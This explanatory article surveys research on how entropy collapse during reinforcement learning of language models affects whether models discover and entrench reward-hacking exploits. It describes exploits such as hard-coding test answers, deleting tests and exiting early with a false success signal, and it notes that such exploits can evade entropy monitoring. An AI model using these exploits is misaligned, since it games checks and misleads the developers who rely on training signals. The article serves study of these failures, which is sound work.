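# Entropy collapse and reward hacking in the reinforcement learning of language models

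## What do policy entropy and reward hacking mean, and why might they be linked?

Entropy collapse and reward hacking are two common outcomes of training a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Entropy collapse is a fast, lasting fall in the variety of outputs, after which the model responds to a given prompt in nearly the same way each time. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, as when the model writes a program that returns the expected test answers without computing them.

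Policy entropy and reward hacking may be linked because reinforcement learning strengthens what the model has already tried. The more a model's outputs vary, the more approaches it tries, and these may include both honest solutions and ways to cheat.

Much of the relevant work uses rewards that a program can compute, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used such rewards to train a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking. Tests also have gaps, because they cover only some inputs.

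### One training step

In an invented task, a model must write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the length of the longest unbroken rising stretch. The prompt includes three example tests: [3, 5, 7, 2] should give 3, [9, 4] should give 1, and [1, 2, 2, 3] should give 2. A program that passes all three earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0.

The intended solution is a short loop. But the model can also hard-code the answers by writing three "if" statements that check for the three lists and return 3, 1 and 2. That program earns the full reward but is useless on any other list.

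In reinforcement learning, a language model is a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and draws each one at random from a distribution that depends on everything before it, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. A *rollout* is one complete output or, for a model that edits files and runs commands, one complete attempt at the task.

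A training step starts with a group of rollouts for the same prompt. Say there are eight, of which two contain a correct loop, one hard-codes the answers, and five have bugs and fail. The training algorithm converts the eight rewards into *advantages*. An advantage is how far a rollout's reward is above or below a baseline, and it sets the direction and size of the update.

Where the baseline comes from depends on the algorithm. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or *GRPO*, which uses the average reward of the group. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

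A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, the group mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is 0.48 if we divide by the number of rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does.

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with a correct loop | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 with hard-coded answers | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 with bugs | 0 | −0.77 |

The update then makes rollouts that score above the group average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so the hard-coded program gains as much per token as the two correct ones. *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) makes the general point that training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates the intent behind it, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

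Dividing by the standard deviation gives a success a larger advantage when it is rare in its group. If the hard-coded program had been the only one of the eight to pass, its advantage would have been 2.65, about twice as large. When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, every advantage is zero, so the group supplies no signal.

A successful exploit can cause that state by itself. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small model could earn extra reward by using a word, such as "silver", that was unrelated to its writing task. The variance of this extra reward within groups peaked when about half of the rollouts contained the word, and fell back to zero once nearly all of them did.

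GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* described it, also includes a *KL penalty*. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient that controls the penalty's strength to 0.04, while DeepSeek-AI set it to 0.001. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which trained a small model against a second language model acting as judge, left the penalty out. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty did not hold the policy near its starting point.

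Real training runs also use many more rollouts than a single group of eight. Each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, so even an unlikely output has many chances to appear.

### Policy entropy

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define it for a given prompt as

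H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of a possible output and the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose the model writes only four programs for the task above: the correct loop, a loop that wrongly counts equal neighbours as rising, a program that wrongly sorts the list first, and the hard-coded one. If each has probability 0.25, then H = 4 × 0.25 × log 4, which is 1.39 with natural logarithms. This is the highest possible value of H for four programs. If one program has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, H is 0.17.

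The chance that all eight rollouts in a group contain the same program is 1 in 16,384 under the even distribution and at least 78% under the peaked one.

Entropy does not depend on which program is most likely. A policy that puts 0.97 on the correct loop has the same entropy as one that puts 0.97 on the hard-coded answers, provided the remaining probability is spread in the same way. A model with low entropy may therefore have settled on either solving the task or cheating.

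Nobody can list every program a real model might write, so researchers usually compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position and average over the tokens. This average is an imperfect measure of how varied the model's strategies are, because the choice between solving a problem and hard-coding the answer may depend on a few tokens among several hundred. Still, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* and found that it rose and fell quite closely with the diversity of responses in their runs on mathematical problems.

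*Entropy collapse* is a fast, lasting fall in policy entropy during training, after which rollouts for the same prompt are nearly alike. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that entropy drops sharply early in training, across many runs, unless developers intervene. Much of this drop occurs because the update tends to add probability to tokens that were already likely.

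### Exploits, base rates and onset

An *exploit* is a way of earning reward without doing the intended task. *Reward hacking* is earning reward through exploits, and the *hack rate* is the share of rollouts that use one. In the group of eight above, the exploit is hard-coding the visible answers, and the hack rate is one in eight. Other exploits in coding tasks include deleting or rewriting the tests and making the program exit early with a signal of success.

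In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) define reward hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward, and describe this as the first formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, a condition they found to be very demanding. Prime Intellect's working definition is looser and also includes cases where the proxy rises while real ability stays flat. Terms such as "specification gaming" and "reward gaming" have much the same meaning, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

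*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used a real task much like the invented one, training models on 950 programming exercises with the example tests visible in the prompt. A program earned full reward if it passed either the complete test suite or just the examples. In one rollout, the model's program for a grid-colouring problem returned 3, 6 and 580986 for the three example inputs and 0 for everything else. The prompts included a request for the most minimalist code possible, which encourages this shortcut, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often models would take it under ordinary prompts.

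Deng and colleagues labelled a program a hack only if it passed every visible example and none of the other tests. They did not count a flawed but real attempt at solving the problem that happened to pass the examples and some of the other tests. Hack rates from different studies depend on how each study defines a hack.

The *base rate* of an exploit is the probability that a rollout contains it before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers can measure it by sampling responses from the policy before this training and counting those that contain the exploit. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 kinds of degenerate answer that language-model judges sometimes accept, such as a lone bracket, and found 19 such answers in 174,760 responses, or about 1 in 9,200.

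Counting exploits in sampled rollouts is a poor way to estimate a base rate that low. Deng and colleagues drew 256 rollouts per problem in the experiment with visible tests. An exploit with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear in only about one in forty sets of that size, so a count of zero does not mean the base rate is zero. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tests an alternative. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few tokens that lead towards the exploit, record how often the model then uses it, and weight the result by how likely the model was to write those tokens unprompted.

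*Onset* is the training step at which the hack rate first passes a stated threshold. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at half of rollouts. Lyu and colleagues required only a rise of five percentage points over the starting level that lasts for two evaluations in a row, so their onsets are not comparable with those in *SimHack*. The base rate is not a substitute for onset. Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher base rate could take longer to reach a hack rate of one half, because the rest of the training set-up also affects the timing.

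### The limiting claim and the entrenchment claim

The *limiting claim* is that entropy collapse keeps models from finding rare exploits. An update can strengthen an exploit only if the policy samples it and the reward function gives it a high enough score. If collapse first moves nearly all probability onto other outputs, the exploit may never appear in a rollout and so never be rewarded.

The *entrenchment claim* is that entropy collapse fixes in place any exploit that earns reward early. As the policy concentrates on the exploit, it stops sampling alternatives that might replace the exploit. Once the rollouts in each group are all alike and earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the reward no longer changes the policy.

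These predictions can both be true, though they look like opposites, because the first concerns an exploit that the policy has not yet sampled and the second concerns one that has already earned reward. In the invented task, the correct loop might earn the reward in the early groups and crowd out the "if" statements before the model writes them. In another run, the "if" statements might be the only program in the first group to pass, receive the advantage of 2.65, and crowd out the loop.

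Both cases can occur in one run, if the policy settles on one exploit and therefore stops producing another. Something close to this happened in a run by Lyu and colleagues, who had planted two exploits in the starting policy. The judge accepted the second exploit more readily than the first, but the model had stopped producing the second and kept using the first until the end of training.

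## Why does entropy fall during training, and what is lost when it does?

The limiting claim and the entrenchment claim both assume that training itself lowers entropy and that the model loses alternatives as a result. There is good evidence that training lowers entropy on tasks with a single answer, such as mathematics problems. The assumption that the model loses alternatives as a result is only partly right, because the usual measure of entropy includes variety in wording as well as in strategy.

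### The covariance between probability and advantage

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, explains that entropy falls when the outputs that earn the reward are mostly ones the model was already likely to produce, and rises when an unlikely output earns it.

A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible next token and then converts the logits into probabilities. For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately

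ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

where a is a possible action (a token, or a whole output), π(a) is its probability before the update, and Δz(a) is the change in its logit. The covariance is taken over actions drawn from the policy, and it is positive when likely actions tend to gain more than unlikely ones. The minus sign turns a positive covariance into a fall in entropy.

How far each logit moves depends on the training algorithm. In one version, the natural policy gradient, it moves by ηA(a), where η is the step size and A(a) is the advantage. The expression then becomes

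ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a))

The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies the advantage by π(a). This changes the size of the effect in the example below but not its direction.

Suppose the model writes only two programs for the rising-stretch task, the correct loop with probability 0.8 and the hard-coded answers with probability 0.2, and that the tests accept only the loop. The average reward is 0.8, so the loop has an advantage of 0.2 and the hard-coded program −0.8. Because these advantages average to zero under the policy, the covariance is simply

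0.8 × 0.2 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.8) × log 0.2 = 0.22

With η = 0.1, entropy should fall by 0.022, from 0.500 to 0.478, and an exact calculation gives the same result. If a faulty test suite accepted only the hard-coded program, the covariance would be −0.22 and entropy would rise by about 0.022.

| Probability of the rewarded program | Entropy before the update | Covariance | Entropy then |
|---|---|---|---|
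| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.14 | rises |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.22 | rises |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | stays level |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.22 | falls |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | +0.14 | falls |

In this simple case, if only a rare exploit earned reward, entropy would rise until the exploit made up half of the outputs, and then fall. Entropy that falls from the first step suggests that the rewards favour what the model was already doing.

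Cui and colleagues tested the mechanism by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and recording the covariance and the entropy as it learned. The covariance followed much the same curve as the drop in entropy. It stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's likely answers are usually right. The covariance was concentrated in very few tokens. At the first training step, it averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 across the top 0.02%.

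Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, worked out how reinforcing a single sampled token changes the policy's entropy, H. To a first approximation, entropy always rises if the token's probability is below e^(−H), and can fall if it is above. For the two programs above, their formula gives a fall of 0.09η per unit of advantage when the update reinforces the common program, and a rise of 0.35η when it reinforces the rare one. The policy samples the common program four times as often, so the two effects cancel on average if reward is unrelated to probability. If the common program also tends to earn more reward, the effects no longer cancel and entropy falls.

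Jin and colleagues confirmed that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the collapse. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the tokens that had negative advantages, and another without those that had positive ones. Entropy started at about 0.37, then fell to 0.015 in the first copy and rose to 0.88 in the second. The policy usually samples tokens that are already likely, so positive advantages make them even more likely, while negative advantages shift probability to other tokens.

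In the same researchers' runs, however, the covariance between log-probability and advantage correlated only weakly with the actual change in entropy from step to step. They suspect the cause is AdamW, the optimiser that developers typically use, because it rescales updates in a way the derivation ignores. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the earlier expression, which uses the change in logits, and found that it gave the right direction for entropy in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints. The relation between logits and entropy therefore looks sound, but the covariance with advantage is useful only for explaining the general trend, not for forecasting each step.

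### How fast entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math), ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no KL penalty by default. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps and 94% in the first 800. Accuracy rose at nearly the same pace, with 76% of the gain in the first 200 steps and 93% in the first 800.

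They then fitted a simple law to the two curves:

R = −a·e^H + b

In the equation R = b − ae^H, R is accuracy on validation problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. At zero entropy e^H equals 1, so accuracy cannot exceed b − a. If a were 0.1 and b were 0.6, for example, accuracy would be 0.33 at an entropy of 1, 0.48 at 0.2, and 0.50 at zero. A run whose entropy had already fallen to 0.2 could therefore gain only about two more percentage points of accuracy.

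For the Qwen2.5 models, the curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Switching between three reinforcement learning algorithms did not change the fitted curve.

Most of the fall in entropy happens early in training, which leaves few steps in which to sample a rare exploit beforehand. But the law describes accuracy, not hack rates, and Cui and colleagues chose mathematics and code with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking. They also caution that the law may not be universal, since other groups saw different entropy patterns with different models or with training data from another policy.

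### What speeds up, slows or reverses the fall

Developers often use each batch of rollouts for several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the rollouts, so the later updates are *off-policy*. GRPO limits these updates with *clipping*, which stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. The upper limit holds back rare tokens in particular, since a token with probability 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while one with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6.

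Jin and colleagues varied both the number of updates and the limits while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

| Setting | Final entropy |
|---|---|
| One update per batch, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.118 |
| Two updates per batch, same limits | 0.023 |
| Four updates per batch, same limits | 0.018 |
| Upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 |
| Lower limit reduced to 0.72 | 0.016 |
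| Lower limit raised to 0.88 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |

Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 made entropy rise instead of collapse, because rare tokens with positive advantages could then gain more probability in each batch. Extra off-policy updates made entropy fall faster under the usual limits and rise faster under the higher one.

Entropy also fell further when the training data was less varied. With one update per batch, final entropy was 0.118 on the full dataset but between 0.02 and 0.03 on subsets of 616 problems. At most subset sizes, problems drawn from a few clusters of similar questions led to lower entropy than the same number of problems chosen at random. Experiments on reward hacking often use small datasets, as *SimHack* did, so their models' outputs may lose variety sooner than those of models trained on broader datasets.

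Chen and colleagues gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 at random, so the reward did not depend on the output. The advantage is then unrelated to probability, and the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy. Yet when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens.

The formula misses this effect because it ignores clipping and keeps only first-order terms. Random rewards push the policy back and forth, but the effects on entropy do not fully cancel. In a policy with two actions, these pushes lower entropy on average if the likelier action has a probability below 0.824 and raise it otherwise. At 0.95, a push away from the likelier action adds more entropy than an equal push towards it removes. Clipping changes this balance because rare tokens reach the upper clipping limit soonest and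 lose part of their gains.

Clipping is not the main cause of ordinary entropy collapse, though. In runs by Jin and colleagues with real rewards and no clipping, entropy still fell from about 0.37 to 0.07.

### Does losing entropy make a model more accurate?

Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal link, although the fitted law might suggest that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy. In their random-reward runs without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often improved; with clipping, entropy fell and accuracy sometimes declined. On harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress with clipping on. Chen and colleagues argue that concentrating probability on the model's likely answers helps when those answers are already correct and can do harm when they are wrong.

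Two other results agree with them. Jin and colleagues adjusted the training objective to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose, ending higher than in the run whose entropy collapsed. Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on two model sizes and found that the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. The law therefore describes how entropy and accuracy change together in runs where nobody controls entropy.

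### Token entropy and variety of strategy

A model can vary its wording without varying its approach. In the rising-stretch task, it might write the same loop with twenty different sets of variable names, and the tokens for those names would have high entropy.

Conversely, average per-token entropy can be very low while the model still splits evenly between two strategies. Suppose a program is 300 tokens long, and one token commits the model to either the loop or the hard-coded answers, with equal probability, while every other token is certain. Half of the rollouts would hard-code the answers, but the entropy of the whole program would be only log 2, or 0.69. Averaged over 300 tokens, that is 0.0023, lower than any final entropy in the table above.

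A model whose token entropy has collapsed can still produce many different outputs. The entropy of a whole output is roughly the sum of its token entropies, so 0.018 per token adds up to about 5.4 over 300 tokens, which is the entropy of a uniform choice among about 200 outputs. Token entropy alone can't distinguish 200 different strategies from one strategy worded 200 ways.

Yu and colleagues divide total entropy exactly into parts, including uncertainty about whether the output will earn the reward, variety among failures, and variety among successes. For valid solutions, they separate the choice of strategy from the different ways of writing it out. At the end of training, failed outputs had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 models they compared. A model can therefore lose entropy just by failing less often, without giving up any correct strategy.

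To measure the diversity of strategies directly, the researchers sorted correct solutions by approach and computed an effective number of strategies, e^H, where H is the entropy over strategies instead of tokens. One of the six objectives, a variant of GRPO called GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Yet the 3-billion-parameter model kept 84% of its effective strategies, and the 7-billion one kept 86%. With the other five objectives, the models kept between 89% and almost 100%. The experiment used one model family and one random seed.

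These figures are only indirect evidence about exploits because they cover valid solutions. Exploits, which pass the check by invalid means, would come under a separate term. The effective number also changes little when a rare strategy disappears. If two strategies share nearly all the probability and a third has 0.1%, losing the third lowers the number by less than 1%. The loss was clearer in repeated sampling, where the smaller model solved 92.8% of problems at least once in 64 attempts before training and 85.6% after training with GTPO.

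Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, also found a moderate loss of approaches. They selected 469 mathematics problems that can be solved by at least three approaches, and had a language model group correct solutions by approach. Among 16 correct solutions to a problem from a 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of distinct approaches fell from 2.30 before GRPO training to 1.79 after it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 1.96 to 1.76.

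They also tested three methods that reward variety in wording, equations or text embeddings during training. The outputs looked more diverse, but all three methods left the model with fewer approaches than the base model had, and in four of the six comparisons they left fewer than plain GRPO. Jin and colleagues' report that entropy matches response diversity needs the same caution, because they measured diversity by counting repeated word sequences. *DyJR* (2026) likewise notes that token entropy cannot distinguish different reasoning procedures from different wording.

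However, some of the variety lost in training is variety of meaning. *BODHI* (2026) sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points in partly written solutions and grouped them by meaning. Models trained by reinforcement learning produced a less diverse set of meanings. In a maze task, their entropy also fell in corridors, where there is only one way forward, so that part of the fall did not reflect a loss of strategies.

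### Entropy in agents

The evidence for the steady fall described so far comes mainly from tasks in which the model writes one answer. Entropy can change quite differently in an *agent*, which acts over several turns and sees the result of each action.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained models on tasks that included box-pushing puzzles, web shopping and mathematics. They found runs in which entropy stayed stable or even rose while the reasoning stopped depending on the problem. The model had several ways of phrasing its reasoning for any one prompt, but used much the same phrases for every prompt. They call this *template collapse*, and explain it with a standard identity:

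H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Z is the reasoning text, and X is the prompt plus everything that has happened so far. Ordinary entropy measures track H(Z|X), the variety of reasoning for a given prompt. The *mutual information*, I(X;Z), measures how much can be inferred from the reasoning about which prompt it came from. Mutual information can fall to zero while H(Z|X) stays high.

The researchers estimated mutual information by computing how likely the model would be to write each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning is no more likely under its own prompt than under the others, the model is using a template. Across runs with different training settings, their best estimate of mutual information had a correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. The correlation for mutual information is modest,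 but the estimate also started to fall before performance did, so it could serve as a warning.

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts on which all rollouts earn similar rewards. The advantages on these prompts are close to zero, so the update comes mostly from the KL penalty and any entropy bonus, which act the same way on every prompt. When they trained separate models on prompts grouped by the spread of their rewards, they found that the narrower the spread, the lower both task success and mutual information were.

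A general-purpose exploit could produce the same pattern. A program that exits early with a success signal works equally well on many tasks, and a model could write varied reasoning around it. Someone monitoring entropy could then see it stay stable and miss that the model had stopped working on the problem.

Li, Im and Li (2026) found in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* that entropy in agents can fall, surge and fall again several times in one run. They trained models on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Entropy dropped at first as the models learned to write tool calls in the required format. By then, successful and failed attempts had become so similar in the model's internal representations that lowering the probability of the failures also lowered that of the successes. The most likely outputs lost probability and entropy rose sharply, as the covariance expression predicts when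 the covariance is negative.

As attempts became more varied during the surge, updates against failed attempts did less damage to successful ones, and the policy concentrated again until the next surge. During surges, the models repeated sentences and chose product features that did not appear on the page, and these behaviors could persist into later cycles. An exploit that is missing from the rollouts when entropy is low might therefore reappear in the next surge, though Li and colleagues did not test for this.

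### Why low entropy does not rule out an exploit

The conversion from logits to probabilities never gives a token a probability of zero, so entropy collapse can make an exploit very rare but not impossible. The measured entropy gives almost no indication of how rare. Suppose the hard-coded program has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the correct loop has the rest. The entropy of the whole output is then about 0.001, or 0.000003 per token over 300 tokens. In practice, nobody could distinguish this policy from one with an exploit a thousand times rarer by comparing their entropy.

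DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts per step. At that rate, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per rollout would appear about once every 20 steps. One with a probability of 1 in 10 million would appear about once every 20,000 steps, which is more steps than the entire run had.

Sampling settings can also prevent an exploit from being sampled, even if the policy hasn't changed. Yu and colleagues generated rollouts with a *top-p* setting of 0.95, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. An exploit that begins with a token outside this group cannot be sampled at that point. Jin and colleagues used no such cut-off, so a rare first token remained possible. To learn whether an exploit can still occur, a developer has to estimate its probability under the settings that generate the rollouts.

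## Can falling entropy stop a model from finding a rare exploit?

Falling entropy can stop a model from finding an exploit, but only if the exploit is very rare at the start and becomes rarer before any rollout contains it. This conclusion depends on the premises that training strengthens only the outputs the policy samples and that the policy samples unusual outputs less often as entropy falls.

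### Who has argued this

Turner (2022) made an early argument of this kind in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner disputed the idea that trained agents will come to seek reward for its own sake and will *wirehead*, meaning take control of the signal that rewards them. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm eventually reaches the policy with the highest reward, which could well be wireheading. Turner replies that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent would do, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A real agent may never try wireheading and so never learn to seek it, just as people do not become addicted to drugs they never try.

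Turner also considers an agent that happens to press its own reward button early in training. The reward would make it more likely to press the button again, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects. The argument therefore holds only if the agent does not sample the exploit early in training, when entropy is usually highest.

The essay does not discuss entropy, and Turner had not yet analysed how pretraining as a language model would change the argument. A pretrained model may already sometimes write programs that fit only the visible tests, without pursuing reward, so an agent that tries to avoid cheating could still cheat by accident. EleutherAI found signs of such unintentional exploits when it fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits. Of the 56 exploits sampled at an early checkpoint, 62.5% came after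 reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, with 192 exploits, the share was 16.7%.

The blog post *rlvr entropy collapse* (2025) argues more directly that as entropy decreases, the model explores less and becomes less able to find novel solutions. EleutherAI reasons that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the hack rate is tiny compared with the number of rollouts. It adds that such a rate is hard to estimate, and that developers may overlook a different exploit with a higher hack rate.

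*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also reports that reward hacking "requires exploration", because models often played several games before they found the hack. But those models were learning from earlier games in their context, so the result provides little evidence about entropy during training.

Training can also strengthen outputs that it hasn't sampled. All of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so rewarding a hack on just one problem can make hacks more likely on many others. Deng and colleagues included this effect in their simulator of training runs, which they used to identify the problems most likely to spread hacking. On one of these problems, the model's program returned 0 for an input of 1 and otherwise returned the input unchanged.

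### Can training go beyond what the base model samples?

The training algorithm reinforces an exploit as it would any other output that earns reward, so research on whether training can bring out rare correct solutions is relevant to rare exploits. This research usually measures *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve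 nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve.

Lower entropy explains only part of this loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution over tokens, until its output entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training had changed which outputs were likely, and a higher temperature did not undo that. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped only slightly, and adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much worse.

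The main reply came from work on ProRL, a method for unusually long training runs. That work attributes the problem to entropy collapse, after which "the policy prematurely commits to a narrow set of outputs" (quoted in the post *rlvr entropy collapse*). To counter this, ProRL uses a higher upper clipping limit and a KL penalty whose reference model is reset from time to time. According to the same post, pass@1 and pass@16 both improved throughout training.

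*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested ProRL with many more attempts per question, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the benchmark. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. The first version's average token entropy had risen from 0.44 to 0.52 on five mathematics benchmarks, while the entropy of its final answers had halved. A model can therefore stop finding rare solutions even if its token entropy does not collapse.

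Wu and colleagues also found more direct evidence that unsampled outputs become less likely. They took solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to competition problems that neither the base model nor ProRL could solve. The perplexity of these solutions, which is the inverse of the average probability per token, rose from 8.76 under the base model to 14.91 under ProRL. The average probability per token therefore fell by a factor of 1.7, which compounds to about 200 over ten tokens. However, these figures describe particular texts, and a model could reach the same solution, or the same exploit, with different wording.

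Some rare successes did become common. On one graph-colouring task, the base model's single-attempt success rate rounded to zero, though it solved 90% of the problems at least once in 4,096 attempts. The ProRL model succeeded 88% of the time with one attempt. Easier versions of the task may have helped, since the base model already had a success rate of 10 to 14% on some of them.

More recent results are also mixed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 in mathematics by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They attribute this to getting no signal from problems on which every rollout fails. When they first fine-tuned the models on worked solutions to such problems, 20 in each of three rounds, and then chose training problems of suitable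 difficulty, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models'.

In *AuXSpec* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning extended a 27-billion-parameter model's ability to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% before reinforcement learning. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never solved, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved.

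Training often makes rare solutions rarer, particularly in mathematics, but it can also amplify them. Whether training finds a particular exploit depends on how often the policy samples it before the exploit's probability falls.

### The chance of sampling a rare exploit

Suppose a run samples N rollouts at each step, and an exploit starts with probability p₀ that shrinks at a constant rate c. After t steps its probability is p₀e^(−ct). Adding up over a long run, the expected number of rollouts that contain the exploit is

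expected samples ≈ N·p₀ / c

If rollouts are independent and the exploit is rare, the chance that none of them contains it is about

e^(−N·p₀/c)

The table below uses invented values, N = 256 and c = 0.02. At that rate, the exploit's probability halves about every 35 steps. The last column shows the chance of finding the exploit in 1,000 steps if its probability does not fall.

| Starting probability | Expected samples | Chance of finding it | Chance if its probability stays level |
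|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 11.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.28 | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.13 | 12% | 92% |
| 0.000001 | 0.013 | 1.3% | 23% |

As the exploit's probability falls, the run gets about as many chances to sample it in total as it would in 1/c steps (here 50) at the starting probability. The fall hardly matters for an exploit that starts at 9 in 10,000, because the run samples it several times within those 50 steps. It matters most for exploits that start between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

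More rollouts offset the fall. With 100 times as many per step, the chance of finding the one-in-a-million exploit rises from 1.3% to 72%. A hundred different exploits of that rarity would have the same effect, since finding any one of them is enough. Deng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per prompt between 16 and 64 and found that more rollouts could make reward hacking start earlier, which they also attribute to the higher chance of finding an exploit.

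Most exploit rates reported in the literature are too high for falling entropy to offer much protection. EleutherAI sampled about 10,000 programs from GPT-OSS-20b after one step of fine-tuning and estimated an exploit rate of 0.00029. With the values of N and c above, a run would have a 98% chance of sampling an exploit this rare. But the problems contained hints about their exploits, which probably raised the rate.

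Wu and colleagues calculate that an output absent from 8,192 samples could still have a probability of about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. An exploit with that probability would have a 99% chance of appearing in the illustrative run.

The formula also assumes that the exploit's probability keeps falling at the same rate, but most of the fall in entropy comes early in training. If the probability of the one-in-a-million exploit fell to a tenth of its starting value and then stayed there, the chance of finding the exploit within 1,000 steps would be 3.4% instead of 1.3%.

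An exploit that a model finds once may not become common, because a single rewarded rollout produces only one update, which later updates may reverse.

### When does an exploit's probability fall?

Policy entropy can fall while the probability of a particular exploit rises. How that probability changes depends on the exploit's reward, the policy's other outputs, and the update rule.

In the simplest model, each output has its own logit and the update follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update for output a as a change in its logit proportional to

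p_a (r_a − r̄)

where p_a is the output's probability, r_a its reward and r̄ the average reward under the policy. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability of a hack h also depends on what happens to every other logit. Its logarithm grows at the rate

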